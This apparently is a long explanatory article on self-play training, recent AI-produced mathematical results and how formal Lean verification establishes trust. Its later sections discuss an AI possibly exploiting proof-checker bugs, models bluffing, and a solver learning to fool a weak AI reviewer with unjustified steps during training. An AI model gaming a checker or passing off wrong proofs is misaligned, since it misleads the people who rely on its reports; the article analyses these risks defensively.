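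Self-play often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts, without enabling it to solve new ones. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's models with the models they started from. The self-play models did better with few attempts and the original models did better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives similar results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

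Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that training can't produce a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. This is true but matters little in practice because, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. The practical limit is which solutions a model can reach with a realistic amount of computing.

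Sharpening can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making single steps more reliable can bring long arguments within reach. For example, a model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time needs about 38,000 attempts on average. At 99% per step, it needs about three. The model can now prove a theorem that it couldn't prove in practice before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

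Experiments on how training changes a model's answers support the same conclusion. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. Sharpening the original model directly, by favouring answers to which it already gave high probability, brought no consistent gain. They also had the original model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next word differed. This affected about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Training therefore did more than amplify the original model's favoured answers. It changed a small number of word choices, and with those changes the original model could produce most of the improvement.

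The clearest gains at high k come from outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average across five models. They then added a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model further, and repeated this for three rounds. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the original models' score. In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model learned from two-player games. Imitating a larger model raised its average score from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then added 2.4 points. A loop meant to surpass every existing mathematician and model has no such teacher.

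Some evidence suggests that models can gain new abilities without a teacher. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained with a different objective solved every problem that the original model and a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three that neither did. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved before, because the reward gave credit for partial progress. Self-Guided Self-Play similarly rewards the solver for proving easier theorems related to the target. Its solver proved about 130 extra theorems, which is good evidence that a proposer can improve a solver more than practice on a fixed set of problems can.

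Sharpening therefore explains most of the gain in short training runs on small models, but it doesn't set a fixed limit. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar emerging view, that training sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The main uncertainty is the effect of longer training. *What Broke & Why* did not test this, and its result led the team to cancel a longer run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued training past an apparent plateau for 2,000 steps and found a modest but real gain in reasoning.

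### What the curves say about time

More compute still helped at the end of the longest run, but with diminishing returns. Self-Guided Self-Play had proved at most about 64% of its targets after eight million attempts, even assuming it proved every target that ordinary reinforcement learning did. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%. Near that ceiling, the formula implies that doubling the number of attempts multiplies the remaining gap by about 2^(−B). Each further theorem would therefore take more attempts than the last, and about 1,100 of the 3,323 would never be proved. *CompassPlay*, which used a different reward on the same targets, had reached 61% after 150 rounds.

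That ceiling applies to one model with one unchanging Guide. Bailey and colleagues did not vary the model's size, though they expect a larger proposer to write better problems. The formula also assumes a ceiling, so it can't show whether a better system would have one. The exponential growth that Chen and Li consider possible includes trivial theorems, so a fixed list of targets can't reveal it.

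None of these runs supports a forecast for research mathematics. The fitted curve predicts how much of a known list of formal statements, all at undergraduate level or below, one model will eventually prove. Predicting when a loop would solve research problems requires knowing how much more computing each increase in difficulty takes, which these experiments did not measure.

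## Have models already passed human mathematicians, and was self-play the reason?

The published self-play runs levelled off on problems at undergraduate level or below. Large general-purpose models went from school competitions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by November 2026 they had helped to prove or disprove hundreds of open statements. There is much less evidence that they can choose good problems or build theories. OpenAI, which announced most of the results, has disclosed little about how it trained its models.

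### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American reports that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or mathematical software. Three former medallists gave its proofs 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. A Google DeepMind system got the same score. Twenty-six of the 630 contestants scored higher, so the models were still behind the best school students.

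Seven months later, OpenAI was testing a model on research questions, including the ten problems in a challenge called First Proof (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

In May 2026, a model settled a fairly famous open problem for the first time. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Paul Erdős conjectured about 80 years ago that this number grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this during a test on a collection of Erdős problems.

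Other mathematicians soon built on the disproof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI lists five later papers that use it, including one showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. Roughly, that conjecture held that any finite set of numbers has either very many different pairwise sums or very many different pairwise products. The research group Epoch AI wrote in *About FrontierMath* that by July, AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, and gave the unit-distance result as its example.

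The *Ten advances* followed on August 1. Each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one, in fields from group theory to quantum computing. One determined the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. An early version of Astra produced the arguments. People used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model then translated them into Lean.

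OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post that day (2026), took this to mean up to $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's wording suggests that this was the total, which would be about $200 per problem. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had attempted about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%.

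### Four versions of the fluid problem

The autumn's results on fluids are easy to confuse, because they concern slightly different equations. The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid that can't be compressed are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force, such as stirring. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Setting f to zero gives the unforced version of either set of equations. The open question was whether motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the velocity grows without bound in finite time.

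Researchers have now found singularities in all four cases.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth |
| September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. Their September proof extends a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the method as building a flow in layers. Each step adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially until the correction dominates. Then the next step begins.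 Earlier versions needed a rough external force, but the new proof uses a smooth one. Scientific American reports that the pair worked with language models for about a year and made slow progress until a breakthrough on August 15.

OpenAI announced its result on September 8 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and the institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, in infinite space or in a space that repeats. C and D are that a smooth force can make a smooth flow break down in the same two settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. Their fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. Several terms of the equation grow very large,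 but they cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth and the total energy finite.

This solves the official problem but leaves A and B open. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the equations because they had assumed it made no difference. The November proof needs no force, so the fluid breaks down through its own motion.

OpenAI used far more computing on this problem than on its other results. Its staff started on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave separate groups of agents (copies of a model that can use tools and send messages) different versions of each open Millennium problem and some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents found the unforced Euler singularity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas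 between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. By then, work on the problem had used 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

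The agents found the mathematics, but people decided which problems to abandon and which solution to build on.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 problems at once, in 722 papers. Its post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives the average computing used per result, and the accompanying repository has the details. The other figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which analyzed the release four days later.

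| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 (about 9%) |
| Solved fully | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 (21% of the 372) |
| Average computing per result | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but such rates depend heavily on which problems a company chooses. The share of counterexamples matters because a single example can refute a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching. Most of these results needed a general argument instead.

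Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens. The three-hour figure is an average over published results, so if the unsuccessful attempts took just as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each problem with a published result. That would still cost between $1,100 and $11,000, which is cheap for research.

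OpenAI says a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues name one exception, a result on the Riemann zeta function, and infer that it took much more than three hours.

After releasing the collection, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by October 10. At that point, 42% of the problems had a complete Lean proof. In late November, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gave the number of results as 706. The revisions may account for some of the difference from 722.

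The results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in a ranking compiled by AI. One 62-page paper concerns a question that goes back to David Hilbert: can an algorithm decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions? Mathematicians had tried to answer it by looking for a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula, but it relies on two other new papers from the same release.

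### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all these zeros have real part ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from a simple estimate.

AI systems approached the problem in three ways during 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the central line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but the company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. OpenAI's October paper ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8 and therefore, because the zeros are symmetrical about the line, those below 1/8. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis and a generalisation to a family of related functions.

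The error in estimating the number of primes shows how large the last step was. If no zero has a real part above a, the error in the estimate of the number of primes below x is at most about x^a, ignoring factors that grow slowly. There are roughly 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. The October result limits the error there to about 100 trillion (10¹⁴), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 100 million (10⁸).

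In TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says of the October result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Six weeks later, the full proof superseded what that result had shown about the zeta function, though the October result's methods may still be useful.

Alpöge and Claude found the November proof together. By Alpöge's account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where two ideas could perhaps be combined. Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted it. Nobody has a readable version.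 Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages.

There may also be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November. If the draft is correct, proving the hypothesis was not something only AI could do.

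### Ahead at proving, not clearly ahead elsewhere

Models are now superhuman at proving given statements, at least in breadth and speed. No mathematician has resolved more than 200 open problems across most areas of mathematics, let alone at an average of a few hours each. This conclusion doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis or on the 10,000 agents, because the October results mostly came from one agent at a time.

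Models don't yet meet Hilton's standard for a "vastly superhuman" system, which is to give a formal answer within a couple of hours to any question a person could settle in ten years. The average time in October was close to that limit, but it doesn't include the translation into Lean. The model got no publishable result on about nine problems in ten, and nobody knows how many of those a person could have solved in ten years. Open problems are a biased sample because people have already solved many of the problems they find easy, so a fair test would use problems that people have recently solved but not published.

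There is much less evidence about how well models pose problems. Erdős, Hilbert, Riemann and other people wrote the famous questions, and OpenAI's staff decided which ones to give the model. Even the easier problems in the Navier–Stokes effort came from the staff. The agents must have set themselves many smaller goals, since any long proof needs lemmas, but choosing a lemma for a known target is easier than finding a question that will interest mathematicians for decades.

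The evidence on building theories is mixed. Leech and colleagues report that the October zeta paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Combining methods this way can be excellent mathematics, but it isn't a new theory. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, mathematicians will probably need months to work out whether the proofs in the release as a whole contain important new ideas or are mostly combinations of old ones.

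The Riemann hypothesis could have settled the matter. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a solution should require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. A solution now exists, but Williams says it is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the November results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last.

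### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI has said the most about its 2025 Olympiad model. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary of an interview, describes a core team of three researchers who spent two months on the final stage. They used reinforcement learning that could improve reasoning in many fields, including on tasks that are hard to check, and gave the model more time to think. The blogger Tim Kellogg, commenting on the 2025 announcement, also highlighted the reinforcement learning and the extra thinking time, and noted that outsiders could not verify the account.

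OpenAI also described the unit-distance disproof in general terms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor designed to search through proof strategies.

The posts on the later results describe how OpenAI used its models but not how it trained them. The table separates what is public from what is still unknown.

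| Possible cause | Disclosed | Not disclosed for OpenAI's 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI credited a general form of it for the Olympiad model | Which problems the models trained on, and who or what wrote them |
| More thinking time | OpenAI credited it in 2025 and gave an average of three hours for the October results | How the success rate changes with time |
| Many agents | OpenAI used about 100 for Euler and 10,000 for Navier–Stokes | How one agent would have done on the same problems |
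| Formal checking | OpenAI's models translated finished proofs into Lean | Whether Lean also marked answers during training |
| Self-generated problems | Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on variants that Gemini wrote | Whether the models trained on problems written by a model |

OpenAI does not mention self-play in its posts on the August, September or October results. In its post on the zeta zeros, Anthropic describes how Claude approached the problem and credits decades of earlier research by mathematicians. The published accounts of the Riemann proof describe the collaboration between Alpöge and Claude.

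In the most relevant published experiment, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an important but specialised system, solved more Olympiad problems after training on variants of them written by Gemini. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus solved open Erdős problems using only Gemini and Lean. It did not need model-written problems while solving them, but Gemini may have been trained on such problems.

### How much could self-play have contributed?

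Self-play may have contributed without any laboratory announcing it. The problems used in reinforcement learning can come from textbooks, paid experts or another model. A laboratory that wants to train on research-level mathematics will soon run short of human problems with known answers, and it has models that can write new problems and translate them into Lean. At least one large laboratory has very likely tried this, but the gain may have been small. In the small published experiments, training the proposer usually added only a few points.

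OpenAI says that it had been training its September model since August 28, and that the model was already showing unprecedented performance when the Millennium effort began on September 1. Four days is too short to turn a network with random parameters into a research mathematician, so this training probably started from an existing model. A stage of reinforcement learning would fit that description, but so would other kinds of training, and OpenAI doesn't indicate in its post where the training material came from.

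The work of human mathematicians is another possible cause. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, including earlier research on fluids. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's products for their own project. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but it calls this unlikely and points out that the proofs differ significantly.

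The Navier–Stokes effort resembled self-play in one respect. Agents solved a simpler, related problem and used the solution on the harder one, much as the solver in Bailey and colleagues' system learns from easier versions of its targets. But OpenAI's staff chose the simpler problem, which is the proposer's job in self-play, and the agents received the solution in a prompt. The staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI does not say whether that training included any of the agents' work. If it did, the process was closer to self-play.

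To measure how much self-play contributes, a laboratory could give three copies of one model the same amount of training. The first copy would train only on human problems. The second would also get problems from a proposer that never learns, and the third would get problems from a proposer that learns from the solver's results. All three would then attempt the same new open problems, with equal thinking time and one agent each. Comparing the first two copies would show how much the extra problems help, and comparing the last two would show how much training the proposer helps. The laboratory would publish the failures as well as the successes.

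A test on the scale of the October release could detect a small effect. With 4,000 problems and a success rate of about 9%, chance alone would rarely separate two equally good models by more than 1.3 percentage points, or about 50 problems. At three hours per attempt, testing all three models would take about 36,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. By Leech and colleagues' rough estimate, that would cost between $1.2 million and $12 million, which is comparable to what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes alone. Training the models would cost extra.

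## How can a proof be checked when no person has understood it?

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, with only a four-page note. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib announced full confidence in the proof, although nobody had yet explained its ideas. They could do this because Lean splits the question of whether a proof is right into smaller questions, most of which a computer can answer.

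### From the kernel to the claim

Trust in a Lean proof depends on four things.

1. The kernel, which checks every step, must work correctly.
2. The definitions that give words such as "prime" their exact meaning must be the library's own and not altered copies.
3. The formal statement that the code proves must be the one it appears to prove.
4. That statement must match the claim people have in mind.

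Programs can check the first three, but the fourth needs a judgment about meaning.

Lean's kernel can have bugs like any other program. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Both the kernel and an outside checker called nanoda accepted it. The proof was worthless, because the same kernel bug allowed anyone to prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped a check on part of certain type definitions, and the proof put something in that part that a week-old copy of nanoda also failed to reject. De Moura and colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug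 report.

The case started an argument about whether second checkers are worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that fooling both programs took two separate bugs, and that the one in nanoda had already been fixed by the time the false proof appeared. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof, which seems a good reason to keep using several checkers and to update them.

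By October, Lean came with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026) adds in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a compiler bug could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. It also relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. To undermine the guarantee, a bug in that kernel would have to let through a false proof about con-leche that every other checker also accepted.

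Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, warns in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false. He saw no sign of this happening. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

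Definitions are harder to verify than proof steps. Experts have reviewed the more than 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). But many important claims need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives two examples in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

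Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning works for a theorem that a list is complete, but not in general, because a wrong definition can also make a theorem easier to prove.

An error in a shared definition also affects every later theorem that uses it. This is a reason to take seriously the warning in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that a rushed effort to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

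### When 2 − 3 equals 0

Subtraction is a common cause of misformalization, in which a formal statement differs in meaning from the original. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number. Lean gives 0 when the usual answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0. This convention is consistent, but someone who copies a textbook formula into Lean may state a different theorem.

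| Statement about natural numbers | With ordinary subtraction | With Lean's subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| (a − b) + b = a for all a and b | True | False, since (2 − 3) + 3 = 3 |
| If a − b < 0, then a is even | False, since 1 − 2 < 0 | True, since a − b is never below 0 |
| a³ + b³ − c³ = 0 for some a, b and c above 0 | False | True, since 1³ + 1³ − 2³ = 0 |

The condition in the second statement never holds, so Lean would accept any conclusion in place of "a is even". With ordinary subtraction, the third statement would contradict Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean it means only that a³ + b³ can be less than or equal to c³. The kernel is right to accept proofs of both statements. The remedy is to use Lean's integers, where 2 − 3 is −1, or to write the third equation as a³ + b³ = c³.

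Buzzard's Xena post has an example without subtraction. It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The definition looks right and Lean accepts it, but the statement can't be proved, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People tend to notice errors that make a statement false, because attempts to prove the statement fail and someone may find a counterexample. Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because the proof is still valid. miniF2F, a standard test made of competition problems, has contained both kinds. The Lean package index Reservoir lists a corrected version, whose editors removed the known false statements and strengthened many others.

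Bad translations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but the value of a published result depends on the formal statement matching the claim.

### Checking the October release

OpenAI's ten August results all came with Lean certificates, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that none contained a "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Lean coverage of the October release was much less complete, at 42% in the first count. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, gives the underlying figures as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, so the percentage appears to be a share of the papers, not of the 372 problems.

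OpenAI withdrew the three preprints within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues consider the 14 repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

A closer look at the certificates then lowered the count. By November 12, Buzzard put the number of theorems with Lean code at 290, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, or 35% of the 722 papers. One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, saying only that it was sharing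 formalizations of many of the proofs and would add more.

Nobody had systematically matched the remaining formal statements to the papers by then, though Buzzard had no reason to expect problems. Some results have had more attention. The paper that excluded zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the strip has a formal statement that is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues say this makes the statement hard to rig, and link to an independent check of the proof. The November proof has since confirmed the result for the zeta function by a different method.

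Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The three October withdrawals add little to this evidence because they all came from one error. About 58% of the papers had no certificate, so a single error was more likely than not to occur among those papers even if certificates made no difference.

A certificate also covers only the Lean proof, which may differ from the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true, but a mathematician who studies the written proof is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

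The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra checked that result, which came from an internal system "significantly more capable" than Astra. The weaker model could do this because it only had to produce code that Lean would accept. If a checker had to be as capable as the system it checks, finding one would become harder as models improve, and Lean avoids that problem.

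### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ, where only the remainder after division by a large number p matters. The conjecture is that when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding one would also solve a huge range of other problems quickly. The October release included a proof with a Lean certificate.

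Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, began reading the paper that night. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as saying that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. To find out what one part of the construction was supposed to guarantee, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

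Moshkovitz then spent most of the next few weeks on the proof with Astra, other experts, and Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that Moshkovitz gave two talks on it in late October and a three-hour public lecture on November 4. She could explain where earlier attempts got stuck and how the proof's new code (a way of representing data with built-in redundancy) gets past that point. The lecture did not reach the soundness analysis, one of the two main parts of a proof like this, and experts were still working on clearer written versions.

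So a partial explanation came about a month after the certificate. Normally, experts accept a long proof only as they come to understand it. Here they had strong evidence that the theorem was true before they understood why, so they could concentrate on learning from the proof instead of looking for a fatal error.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann proof is harder to understand but in some ways easier to check. Eight days before its release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the answers for this proof.

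| Question | What the community did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Relied on the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the proved theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib |
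| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several other checkers accepted it |

Compiling this much code is an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. AI-written code could also be malicious. For the Riemann proof, the checkers worked on an exported file that couldn't run any code.

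The third question matters because a long archive could redefine a term without readers noticing. If it contained its own version of the zeta function, for example, the final theorem could look exactly like the Riemann hypothesis but be trivial. A separate file that uses only Mathlib rules this out.

The first question was easy because the prover had no part in writing the statement, which existed before the proof. If the same 17 million lines had ended in a statement that relied on thousands of new definitions, the kernel would still have accepted them, but people would have had much less reason to trust the result. The community certified the original hypothesis, but its announcement does not cover Alpöge's generalisation to related functions.

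On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems in the draft that AI models had helped them find. A day after both releases, the proof Alpöge released, which nobody could read, was more trustworthy than Masullo's readable draft.

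### Checking proofs in ordinary language

Those AI models found the reported problems in Masullo's draft without Lean. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent with this kind of review built in. Aletheia has three parts, all based on the Gemini model. A generator writes a proof in ordinary language, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser tries to correct them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the proof or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

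The model often recognises flaws in the finished text that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. Training may encourage models to guess or bluff, and a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. The separate check worked better than giving the model more time to think.

Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 Olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those 29. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of PhD-level exercises, and just over 82% of those solutions were right. Feng and colleagues value its ability to report failure, because experts have little time for checking and may prefer fewer, more reliable answers.

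Still, more than one in six of the approved solutions to the harder problems could be wrong. Some errors are also hard to spot. With web access, the model mostly stopped inventing papers, but it sometimes cited real papers for results they didn't contain.

These error rates would be a serious problem for long proofs. If a theorem depends on 20 lemmas, and each independently has a 96% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 44% chance of being right. At 82% per lemma, it has a 2% chance. This is only a rough illustration, because real errors aren't independent and many can be repaired. A Lean proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer, because the kernel checks every line equally strictly.

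First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, showed that people also struggle with this kind of checking. Mathematicians supplied ten lemmas from their own research, and AI developers had about a week to produce proofs. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify its model's attempts, consulted experts, and sometimes had people choose the best of several attempts. The company first thought its proof of the second lemma was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Six days after posting the proofs, it considered five likely correct, and several others were still under review.

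### How a solver learns to fool a weak marker

Mistakenly approving a proof in a finished paper is a single error, but during training the approval also rewards the solver, which then learns to produce more proofs like it.

Suppose a solver makes eight attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. In seven it reports that it is stuck. In the eighth it writes "by a standard argument" at the difficult step, and an AI reviewer accepts the proof. Under the training rule described earlier, the accepted proof gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the other attempts gets about −0.4. Training makes accepted answers more common, whether or not the solver intends to deceive, and on problems beyond its ability, any accepted proof is wrong.

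The danger grows as problems get harder. Let s be the share of the solver's proofs that are correct, and e the share of wrong proofs that the reviewer accepts. If it also accepts every correct proof, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

s / (s + (1 − s)e).

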